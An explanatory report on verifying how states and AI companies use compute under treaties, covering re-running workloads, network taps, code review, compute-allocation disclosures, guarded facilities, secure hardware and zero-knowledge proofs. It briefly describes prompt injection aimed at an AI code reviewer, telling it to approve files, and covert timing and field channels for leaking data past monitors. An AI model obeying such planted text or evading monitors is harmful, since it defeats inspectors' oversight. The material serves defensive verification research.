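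A matching result does not show how long the operator's chips took to produce it, so the chip-hours in the ledger could still be wrong. If the customer inference needed only 9 million chip-hours, the operator would have another 3 million to spare, enough for 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The verifier therefore has to time the re-run on similar chips, or estimate the time from details the operator disclosed. Cankaya suggests using the batch sizes and the division of work among chips to simulate how busy the hardware must have been, then comparing the result with what the site produced.

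#### Work that appears twice

Duplicated operations make compute use harder to account for, and Baker and colleagues treat them as a separate problem. Some duplication is innocent. For example, developers often save memory during training by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the forward pass raises the total computation from three units to four. A verifier who calculated the expected chip-hours from the model's size alone would find a quarter of the time unexplained, but the declared code would show the reason.

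An operator could also run a job once and record it twice in the ledger. Both entries would pass a re-run, because both describe a real calculation with the right answer. Double-counting could be less obvious in an inference service. When many users' prompts begin with the same long document, the service can process the document once and store the result. If the ledger counted the full processing for every request, the operator would have spare chip-hours that appeared to be in use.

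Repeated hashes would expose an exact copy, but changing one character of the input produces a different hash. Cankaya suggests having the chips combine their intermediate results with fresh random numbers from the verifier while they work. That would make it harder to reuse an old answer, because the operator would also need to have kept the intermediate results.

#### Filling the memory

Another way to show that a machine is doing nothing else is to fill its memory so that other work won't fit. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* describes how to do this with an idle machine. The verifier sends a short random number, which the machine expands by a slow calculation into enough data to fill nearly all its memory. The verifier then keeps asking questions that the machine can answer quickly only if it still holds all the data. If the operator had deleted some to make room for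 secret work, the machine would have to recalculate the missing data and would answer late.

Memory checks could help confirm the idle hours in the ledger. They are much harder to run on a machine that is doing permitted work, and the method in the *Notes* relies on cryptography that is far too slow for practical use. The *Notes* also warn that they probably contain major errors. Cankaya treats memory checks as an optional addition to taps and expects that filling a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its storage drives would take hours.

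### Whose hardware repeats the work

If the re-run takes place on hardware that the verifier trusts, the verifier can learn which program is running. It can then check the program as well as the output, for instance by confirming that the model is on an approved list or that the code never changes any parameters. Judging the purpose of an unfamiliar program is harder. The operator also has to let code, parameters and customers' data onto a machine that might leak them.

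The verifier does not need to trust the fast chips that re-run the work. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple device that the verifier does trust gives an ordinary AI chip the inputs but not the answer the operator declared, then compares the chip's result with that answer. A tampered chip would have to do the calculation to produce a match, because it could not copy the declared answer.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) runs the same job on several computers, none of which has to be trusted individually. The customer is guaranteed the right result if at least one computer is honest. In a treaty, each side could own one machine and a neutral country could own a third. The method needs identical results from different hardware, which *Verde* achieves by controlling the order of the operations.

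#### Checking only sizes

Re-running the work on the operator's own hardware better protects the operator's secrets, but the verifier then cannot be sure which program is running. The verifier can still measure how much data goes in, how much comes out and how much computing happens in between. Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* that these measurements can be enough to rule out the training of a leading model.

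During inference with a fixed model, each answer depends only on its own prompt, so the operator can reproduce any answer from a small input with little computing. Even a million-token prompt is only 2 megabytes at two bytes per token. The operator commits to the model and code in advance, and the verifier then asks it to reproduce randomly chosen outputs within set limits on input size and computing.

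A large training run cannot pass such a test as a single job, because reproducing the final model from a trillion tokens of text would require 2 terabytes of input, a million times as much as the longest prompt. Presenting each training step as a separate job would also require too much input, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, which are not part of the model committed in advance. For a model with a trillion parameters, the parameters and the optimizer's records take up at least 10 terabytes, five million times the size of the longest prompt.

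Reuter and colleagues argue that even training algorithms designed to evade the test could not produce a leading model undetected. The test has a much smaller margin of safety against minor changes to a finished model. Some fine-tuning methods adjust only about 10 million numbers. At two bytes each, these take up 20 megabytes, just ten times the size of the longest prompt. The verifier would also have to limit how often the operator may commit to a new model, since each replacement could contain the results of secret training.

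*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to limit how much unexplained information can leave the chips. The verifier periodically asks the operator to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. If the computation gives the actual next token a probability p, the token can carry at most about −log₂ p bits of unexplained information, which is 0.0145 bits when p is 99 per cent. At that limit, the 72-chip group described earlier, which sends about 700,000 tokens a second, could leak roughly 1.3 kilobytes a second. Leaking a trillion-byte model update at that rate would take 25 years.

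Under this limit, the chips can still do secret work, but the results get out very slowly as long as no other route exists. An operator might try to send data by radio or along the power cables. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them.

### What samples reveal about a national programme

A verifier who can inspect the programs in a random sample can also use the sample to estimate how a country divides its declared compute among different kinds of work. If 90 out of 300 randomly drawn chip-hours were spent on training, then training takes up about 30 per cent of the country's declared compute, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. The verifier could also break the sample down into pre-training, fine-tuning and experiments, or by model.

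A run that used 1 per cent of the declared chip-hours would have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, and the verifier could then work out its size by following its chain of checkpoints back to the start. If China had declared all of its estimated 1.9 million H100-equivalents and used them for ninety days, 1 per cent would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To find runs of 10²⁵ FLOP with the same probability, the verifier would need around 1,800 samples.

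Checks on the operator's own hardware reveal far less. They could show that no leading model was being trained at the monitored sites, which may be all that an agreement requires. But a rival would not learn which models the country runs, how good they are or who uses them.

Neither kind of check covers data centres built in secret. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a discussion of the network-tap design on the forum LessWrong, describes the remedies for this gap as more political than technical.

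## Reading code, logs and workload records

Re-running a job confirms that a program turns certain inputs into a certain output, but somebody has to read the program and the records around it to find out what the job was for.

### What the files contain

| Record | What a reader can learn | What a sensor might show |
|---|---|---|
| Model definition (the code that lays out the model's layers and connections) | The architecture and the number of parameters | At most a rough idea of size |
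| Training script | The training method, including any new algorithm | That training is under way, and its rhythm |
| Datasets | Where the examples came from and what they teach | How much data moves |
| Job log | Who ran which experiments, in what order and on how many chips | When the chips were busy |
| Transcripts of a model's conversations | What people or other AI systems used the model for | How much text went in and out |

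Kimpson's current probe could detect that a chip had stopped doing its declared work, but no sensor can identify the source of a dataset, a new algorithm or the purpose of an experiment. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same model twice on equal amounts of text, once to teach it to refuse requests for help with weapons and once to teach it to write faster code for AI chips. The chips do the same arithmetic both times, so only someone who sees the data can tell the runs apart.

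Some possible treaty rules depend entirely on such details. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's draft design, includes a rule that would bar leading models from reasoning in "neuralese" (internal numbers that people cannot read) instead of written words. A model definition can show whether a model feeds such numbers back into itself between steps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists other claims that governments might want to verify and that are not about the quantity of computing, including which safety tests a developer applied, how the model scored and how people use it.

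If a developer finds a new algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the compute, an analyst who counts only FLOP will underestimate the developer's progress. The analyst can find the method by reading the code, but may have to run experiments to find out how much it helps.

### Inspectors and lists of approved programs

The least technical arrangement is to let inspectors read the code at a terminal inside the data centre. If anything is unclear, they can ask the staff, with more freedom to follow up than an automated check allows. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well because both can test many kinds of claims, including those about how a company develops its models.

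But people read slowly. A few hundred random samples are enough to estimate how much computing goes to training, but a forbidden use might occur in one conversation in a million. Cankaya therefore expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. At ten minutes each, a million workloads a day would take about 21,000 inspectors working eight-hour shifts. Inspectors could not read all the training data either. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take one person about 25,000 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute.

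A list of approved programs removes most of that work. The two sides examine a program once and store its hash. A simple device can then check the hash of whatever the operator submits against the list. Cankaya calls this task unambiguous, unlike deciding whether to add a new model to the list, which requires judgement. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version, in which a protected area of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved, though they doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a well-resourced state.

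Lists suit a service that runs the same model for months, but not research, where programs change constantly and every edit produces a new hash. An approved model can also do forbidden work, such as running a covert influence campaign. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, because the program, the parameters and the chip's behaviour all match what was declared. To detect it, the verifier would have to look at what the model wrote.

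### Checking graphs and memory

When a program changes often, a verifier can examine the structure of its calculation instead of the exact text of its code. AI software can represent this structure as a computational graph, a diagram of operations and the numbers that pass between them. Renaming variables or rearranging files doesn't change the graph.

A program can search the graph for a backward pass, or for any operation that writes new values to the parameters. It can also count the arithmetic. Multiplying a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns takes about

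2 × m × k × n operations

because each of the m × n results needs k multiplications and about as many additions. If a model passes 8,192 tokens through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, that one step takes about 1.1 trillion operations. Adding up all the steps gives the size of the job without any of the uncertainty about energy that troubles a power meter.

A program with no backward pass is not necessarily harmless, because some training methods use only forward passes. They make small random changes to the parameters and keep those that improve the results. These methods are usually much less efficient, but a checker that looks only for gradients would miss them. Checking whether the parameters ever change is safer. No graph check could distinguish the two fine-tuning runs described above, because their graphs are identical.

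An operator could also show the verifier one program and run another. Network taps and re-running address this problem, and copies of a chip's memory could too. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor beside the AI chip that saves snapshots of its memory and compares them with the declared workload. A chip that serves users should hold the approved model's parameters and temporary data for the current requests. Training requires the chips to hold more. For example, Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for every parameter, so training a trillion-parameter model with it adds two trillion numbers that inference doesn't need. A large block of unexplained data would justify a closer look, and a second snapshot could show whether the parameters had changed since the first.

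The secure processor would have to take snapshots at times the operator could not predict, or the operator could clear the memory beforehand. Snapshots also miss whatever happens between them, so they work best alongside network taps.

### Programs that no checker can classify

No software can correctly sort every program into "training" and "not training", because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) explains that the theorem applies when the programs are in a general-purpose language, such as Python, and the question is about what they do, not how they are written. No procedure can then answer the question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

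No checker can always tell whether a program will ever train a model. For example, a program could search for a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation and train a small model as soon as it finds one. It would train a model if and only if the equation has a solution. A checker that always worked could therefore determine whether a solution exists for every such equation, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do that.

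Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem concerns the output a program computes from its input, while training is something a program does as it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related result to observable behaviour, including operations that never appear in the output. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for teaching computer science, draws the lesson that automated code review can never provide total guarantees.

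This constrains a verifier less than it might seem to, because the verifier can reject any program that the checker cannot classify and ask the operator to rewrite it. In an audit, the job has usually finished already, so the verifier can re-run it to see what it did.

A checker can examine programs more fully if they are written in a restricted format. *No finite rulebook* notes that exact evaluation is possible for some architectures whose inputs have a fixed length. A checker can also go through every operation in a computational graph with fixed sizes and no open-ended loops. But developers write most AI programs in Python and would have to convert them, and programs that decide what to do next as they run, as AI agents do, may not fit the format at all.

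The most important question for a rival is why somebody ran the program. Rice's theorem also has no bearing on this question, which even a checker that understood every program perfectly could not answer.

### AI systems that report only a verdict

To judge purpose, a reviewer has to consider the code together with the data, notes and transcripts. An AI system could do this inside a sealed facility and release only its conclusion. In *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol that Cankaya summarises, a language model reads private files and may give one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a thousand answers could reveal no more than 250 bytes, which is far too little to leak a program. But the answer to one well-chosen question could still expose a valuable secret, such as whether a company uses a particular training method.

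Existing systems do parts of this job. Anthropic's Clio analyses how customers use its models and passes only general summaries to employees. Cankaya also describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Claude. It returns a verdict, a level of confidence and the evidence it relied on. Their demonstration had it judge power and utilisation readings, which provides little evidence of how well such an inspector would read code.

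Evidence on code comes from commercial security audits. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden VM, software that runs programs and produces cryptographic proofs of the results. Miden has its own low-level language, and hardly any tools existed for reading it. Over six months, AI agents built several, including one that translates the code into a more readable form and one that searches it for suspicious patterns. The tools found real flaws, one of which would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money. The work also produced 95 computer-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library are correct.

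Obscure code is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was a few years ago. But Miden's developers had asked for the audit and wanted the flaws found. An operator with something to hide could write code to mislead the reviewer, or plant text in the files that instructs an AI reviewer to approve them (prompt injection). Cankaya lists resistance to such attacks as an open research question, but suggests that the reviewer only needs to catch enough to deter cheating. Cankaya also suggests that, because the operator has to keep the records, the verifier can examine them again years later with better software, which a violator cannot test against in advance.

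### Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most concrete plan for turning such records into figures. AI companies would publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The larger aim is to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable. In a blog post with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident" in any particular detail.

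The company logs the chip-hours, chip type and time of every workload. The other entries depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Who ran it | What else the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The employee or team responsible | Code and datasets, any jobs or AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the text later goes into training |
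| Internal inference | The internal access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The team responsible | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and which workload it was monitoring |

The company keeps no transcript of conversations it has promised a customer not to store. In one sample log entry, an employee runs a program called train.py on a dataset called web-mix-v9 for 96,000 chip-hours. An auditor would learn almost nothing from those names alone, so the log also has to show where to find the code and the data.

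The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start much of the work. An agent that writes code may use few chip-hours itself but launch an experiment that uses thousands. The log lets an auditor trace the experiment back to the agent, and from there to whoever gave the agent its task.

Next, the company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and uses AI and human judgement to sort the workloads. "Capabilities" research covers anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experimenting on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training better models, and any internal inference that supports these. Idle compute covers spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment that is not yet in use.

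Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from a company that has slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the text later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguards (models that watch for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
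| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts towards capabilities, which brings the totals to 66 and 20 per cent. A power meter might detect the idle share, but it could not separate the 64 per cent from the 4 per cent, because both consist of training runs and experiments.

#### What the auditor checks

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the audit into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see follows the declared split, and that the company has no other compute. For the first task, the auditor can compare log entries with the code, data and transcripts behind them. The second task is the compute accounting described earlier, which requires an inventory of the company's chips.

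The published disclosure would also explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research, which the company would pick at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If a tenth of that compute belonged to misclassified capabilities projects, 30 draws would include at least one of them 96 per cent of the time, though outside experts would still have to recognise it from the description.

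Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires of large developers and later moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers more carefully themselves.

They acknowledge that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under a cap. No audit results support this forecast yet, because companies have not set up the scheme.

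Random checks could achieve that level of accuracy with a fairly small sample if the log were complete. An auditor who drew 49 chip-hours at random and found every one in the right category could say with 95 per cent confidence that less than 6 per cent of all logged chip-hours were miscategorised. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie in judging each case correctly and in ruling out unlogged compute.

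Whether a 6 per cent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the error is 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported capabilities research at the 15 per cent cap could be using 21 per cent, or two-fifths more than the rule allows. That would weaken a slowdown but not defeat it. The same error would be far too large for a cap on single training runs. Six per cent of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents is about 100,000 chips, the size of the example cluster that could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days.

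### Research that counts as both

The split also depends on what the company counts as "capabilities" research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful and may also make it safer. If the company in the first column relabelled a fifth of its capabilities research as safety work, the "other research" figure would rise from 4 to about 17 per cent, even though its chips did the same work.

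In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield look for a definition that would survive such pressure. They want restrictions on the activities it covers to substantially slow AI progress, even if companies rename or rearrange their work, and they want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions. But companies could then no longer use compute outside their allowance for safety research or for giving the public access to their models.

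Westover and Sheffield therefore propose exemptions, including narrow categories of safety research and product development, and would drop those two if they proved too hard to judge. They think perfect classification is impossible because the boundaries are too fuzzy. When in doubt, they would count work as capabilities research, even if some of it is harmless, and they pay little attention to work that needs hardly any compute. This is sensible for a cap, but the published figure for safety research would be deliberately low, which makes it less useful to an analyst who wants to know how much of that research a country does.

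A cruder rule would avoid most of these judgements. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving leading models, which a government could enforce by, for example, requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. An auditor would then only have to confirm that companies were doing no training or research, whatever its purpose.

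### What a national version would need

Dean and Larsen designed their scheme for companies under a government that can punish false reports. A rival government cannot rely on that power. Cankaya's design assumes the worst case, in which a state and all its companies conspire to deceive the verifier. In that case, the logs would need to be backed by physical evidence, such as hashes from network taps, and foreign inspectors would have to take part in the audit.

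The inventory would also have to cover the whole country, including the armed forces, universities and cloud companies. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a design like Cankaya's needs at least chip tracking that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues set the standard for such a system by breaking compliance into smaller claims that, if all true, mean no large-scale compute can have gone to forbidden work.

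Adding up the companies' disclosures would give the wrong national split. When an AI company rents chips from a cloud company, both may report the same chip-hours. A harder problem arises when one company does its research with another company's model, because the company that runs the model records the work as serving customers. Lifland raises this as a way to get around limits on a single company, but it distorts national figures even when nobody is cheating. If a tenth of the 21 per cent of compute that serves customers in the first example went to such research, the true capabilities share would be about 2 percentage points higher than disclosed. To correct this, the verifier would need to match one company's customer records with another's research logs, and if the customer is abroad, the research logs may be in a country that has not agreed to show them.

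## Protecting secrets while allowing detailed checks

Re-running and code analysis both depend on the operator's files, which hold what developers most want to keep from competitors. An inspector who reads a rival's training script can remember its main idea and use it back home. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya's draft design, therefore plans for an operator that may be hiding a violation and a verifier that may be a government conspiring with its own companies to steal models, code and training data.

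### What could leak

Anyone who copies a finished model's parameters, also called weights, can run the model without repeating the training. Algorithmic methods may be worth more than the weights in the long run, because a rival can apply them to every model it trains afterwards. The logs of an inference service contain customers' prompts, which may include contracts, medical questions or unpublished research. An intelligence agency's prompts would show what it is investigating and what it does not yet know, and even the times of its jobs could reveal that an operation is under way.

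Checking only random samples protects conversations much better than it protects training methods or model weights. If the verifier re-runs 300 of a million conversations, the other 999,700 stay private. But every segment of a training run uses the same script, so a single sampled segment exposes the whole method. The verifier also receives a complete checkpoint of the model with that segment.

A secret's size matters because a thief has to get it out of the place where the check happens. The table assumes a hidden channel that carries 1 kilobit per second, such as a faint radio signal. The sizes in the last three rows are illustrative.

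| Secret | Size | Time to copy out |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion one-byte parameters | 1 terabyte | About 250 years |
| Small fine-tuning change (10 million two-byte numbers) | 20 megabytes | 44 hours |
| Training script | 100 kilobytes | 13 minutes |
| Conversation of 1,000 words | 6 kilobytes | 48 seconds |
| Description of a key algorithmic idea | 4 kilobytes | 32 seconds |

The time in the first row is 8 × 10¹² bits divided by 1,000 bits a second, or 8 × 10⁹ seconds. The model would be obsolete long before the copy was complete. To stop the 4-kilobyte idea from leaking within a year, engineers would have to hold the channel to about 0.001 bits a second, a millionth of the rate used above. Cankaya considers a limit of a few kilobits a second realistic, which would protect a large model but not the 4-kilobyte idea.

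The thief also needs something inside the facility that can find the idea and encode it. An AI reviewer could do this because it has to read and understand the code, but a simple device that compares two results could not.

Verification can also make ordinary theft more damaging. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, when a network tap hashes data, the operator has to store all of that data for as long as the agreement allows challenges. A company that normally deletes its customers' prompts after a month might have to keep them for years, and a hacker who broke in could steal much more.

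### Checking equipment that the other side made

The verifier has the opposite worry, that a computer supplied by the operator to re-run the work could report a match whatever the real result. The fault might lie in the chip itself, where it is extremely hard to find. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A supplier could hide a malicious circuit in a component that the chip's designer bought in, a factory could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors without altering the visible wiring, or somebody could swap the silicon inside the package, and a software update could not repair any of these.

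Cankaya therefore proposes that each side distrust every information-processing chip that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. But under this rule the two sides can't trust the same computer, since the operator has to suspect the verifier's chips of leaking and the verifier has to distrust the operator's. Few countries could follow the rule for fast AI chips, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. The draft therefore requires trust only in small, simple devices that hash data, compare results or control what leaves the room.

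### A guarded facility with a narrow exit

One approach is to give the verifier's equipment access to the secrets but almost no way to send them anywhere. In Cankaya's design, the operator's files never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. The checks run there on machines with no network connection. Several computers from different makers repeat the security-critical steps, so that a tampered one would produce a different result from the others. The verifier receives only a statement in a format both sides agreed on in advance, for instance that 300 samples were checked and 300 matched.

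Guards and cameras record who enters and which devices they touch. Sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and can send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors regularly examine the cables and randomly sample the simple analogue parts that control the flow of data.

Secrets could also leak through the channel that is allowed to carry information out. The operator can check every hash that a network tap sends to the verifier by recalculating it, but a tampered tap could still hide a message in the timing, sending a hash slightly early for a 0 and slightly late for a 1. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* therefore proposes passing the hashes through another device that sends them on at times the tap cannot influence. A facility's verdicts would need to be relayed in the same way.

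The operator could also misuse timing to smuggle out the results of secret work. Ordinary network messages also contain fields with arbitrary numbers, which could carry hidden data, so the paper's gateway overwrites these fields. The new numbers must be unpredictable, because hackers can hijack a connection if they can guess its numbers. The two sides therefore generate them jointly, using a digital coin flip that neither can control.

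This arrangement protects models, code and customers' data without requiring either side to trust the other's chips, though both have to trust the guards, the sensors and the building. Cankaya suggests inspection teams of people with diverse backgrounds who watch one another. After an audit, the verifier's computers would have to stay on site or be destroyed there, because they would have held the operator's files.

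Such a facility has been proposed but not built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) includes a similar "mutually verified data center" in a scheme it describes as possible within a few years, given serious effort. Baker and colleagues list small, mutually secured clusters among the infrastructure that states have yet to build. Cankaya calls the draft's own account of possible attacks under-developed and asks security experts to improve it. An attacker can practise in secret on a replica, but to avoid discovery they must beat every layer of protection at once, on every attempt.

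### Protected areas on today's chips

Many processors already contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The maker gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with that key. In a process called attestation, someone elsewhere can check the signature to confirm which program is running before sending it any data.

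For a treaty, both sides could approve a checking program and run it in a TEE. The operator would know exactly which program was reading its files, and the verifier would receive a signed verdict. Ordinary TEEs are designed on the assumption that everything inside the protected area belongs to parties who trust one another. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) removes that assumption by separating the data's owner from the code's provider and letting them interact only in ways that all parties have agreed beforehand.

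The weak point is the chip, because the likely attacker is whoever owns the checking machine. A verifier that owns it could try to read the operator's files, and an operator that owns it could try to forge the verdict. The TEE has to prevent either, even though the attacker has the chip in its own building and may have a national laboratory to take it apart. Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which its white paper lists as out of scope, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post.

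Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector who relied on an American chip would have to believe that nobody had obtained the keys needed to forge the chip's signatures. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own governments.

TEEs are nonetheless the most mature of these technologies, because companies already pay for them to protect data in the cloud. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) calls Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant for AI governance but judges that using it to check workloads still needs research and development. Its main objection is that the protection does not cover jobs that run on several chips, which rules out large training runs. This limit may be out of date, because the survey takes it from an April 2025 report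 that expected Nvidia to add multi-chip support in its next generation.

### Sealed enclosures with their own processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called FlexHEG, that is designed from the start for distrustful governments. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the chip would pass through this processor, which could keep records, encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and sign statements about the chip's work.

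If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes all secrets, including the key for signing statements. A thief would get no data, and an operator who broke in could not use the chip to sign false reports. An optional version would also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

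The guarantee processors could exchange signed messages and combine their records. If 10,000 chips trained a model, each processor would count its own chip's operations, and together they could confirm that the total was below 10²⁵ FLOP without disclosing the total or anything about the program.

FlexHEG would protect the same secrets as a guarded facility, but on the chips that do the original work, so the operator would not have to take files elsewhere. But both sides would have to trust how the devices were made. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the factories to be under international supervision. Inspectors would also take apart randomly chosen finished components and compare them with the design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same project, adds that different parties might need to make the processor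 and the enclosure.

FlexHEG has a political drawback that the other remedies lack. It could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a chip that has missed a compulsory software update, and a government may not want chips that a group of other states can switch off. Petrie and colleagues point out that a version limited to verification would give states no new power to coerce one another.

FlexHEG remains a design. Petrie and colleagues expected strong physical security and the checking software to take several years, and they proposed starting with ordinary locks, seals and cameras around existing servers. In a June 2026 draft, Cankaya was more pessimistic about the enclosure, doubting that engineers will soon, if ever, find a way to protect hardware fully against a highly capable state without human guards. If Cankaya is right, a sealed chip would still need the guarded building it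 was partly meant to replace.

The guarantee processor also could not detect a user's purpose, such as whether someone using an AI system to search a program for security flaws wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to show that an approved model produced a certain answer while keeping the model's parameters secret. The verifier would not need to access or trust the operator's hardware, because a false statement would fail the mathematical check whatever machine produced it.

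For years, these proofs took far too much computing to be practical for large models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on verifying AI, reports that several research groups had been reducing the computing needed over the previous two years. The largest step came on 2 November 2026, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography firm StarkWare. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

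With FlashProve, the operator first calculates a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's exact parameters without revealing them. Then, for each request, a chip produces a proof that the committed model generated the reply. In a simpler scheme, the verifier would ask the operator random questions about the calculation, and an operator who had cheated would almost certainly get one wrong. FlashProve instead derives the questions from hashes, so the operator cannot choose them and the proof needs only one message. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that hash-based proofs should also withstand quantum computers.

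Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
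| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Preparation for each model | About 39 minutes, enough for some 16 million requests |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds. The comparison with ordinary inference is less exact, because the proofs ran the model with 4-bit numbers and the ordinary service used 8-bit numbers.

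FlashProve can prove a reply after it has been generated, so the operator could save the requests and prove only those that the verifier picks. With an overhead of 70 to 95 times, proving every reply would be impractical, but proving one request in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to GPU time. For an audit of 300 samples, as in the earlier examples, one H100 would need about 47 minutes to make the proofs, and the verifier would need about 85 minutes to check them.

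#### What FlashProve leaves out

These figures apply only to requests of up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and AI agents often process far longer texts. The prototype is also built for proofs checked by the user, who already knows the prompt and the reply. A treaty inspector would be checking other people's conversations, and would need a proof that hides the text as well as the model.

The commitment identifies a set of parameters but does not show that the model is safe or that anyone has approved it. Inspectors would have to establish safety and approval separately and then compare fingerprints. Compute accounting would still be necessary, as with re-running.

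Errors in the software are another risk. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and reveals nothing else. But according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), the team does not promise that the three versions of the system (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs) match. If the code is wrong, a proof of almost 19 megabytes is large enough to leak a lot of information, whereas a guarded facility can limit the damage from a faulty program by letting out only a few bits.

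FlashProve's most important omission is training. It makes one commitment to the model's parameters and reuses it for millions of requests, because the parameters stay the same. During training, they change at every step. A ninety-day run with ten-second steps has about 780,000 steps, and making a new 39-minute commitment for each would occupy the test machine for 58 years. Proving only a random sample of steps would greatly reduce this time, but the proof would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimizer update.

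*Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training*, a proposal for such proofs, says that earlier systems handled only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion parameters. Those systems also replaced the chips' ordinary decimal arithmetic with a form suited to cryptography, so the calculation they proved differed slightly from the one developers run. The proposal aims to add less than 10 per cent to the cost of training, and describes even a doubling as too expensive for leading models. Anthropic itself describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Cankaya's draft keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice, which would replace the guarded facility if they mature.

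Other cryptographic methods let a computer work on data it cannot read, either by keeping the data encrypted throughout or by splitting it among several parties. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add significant overhead.

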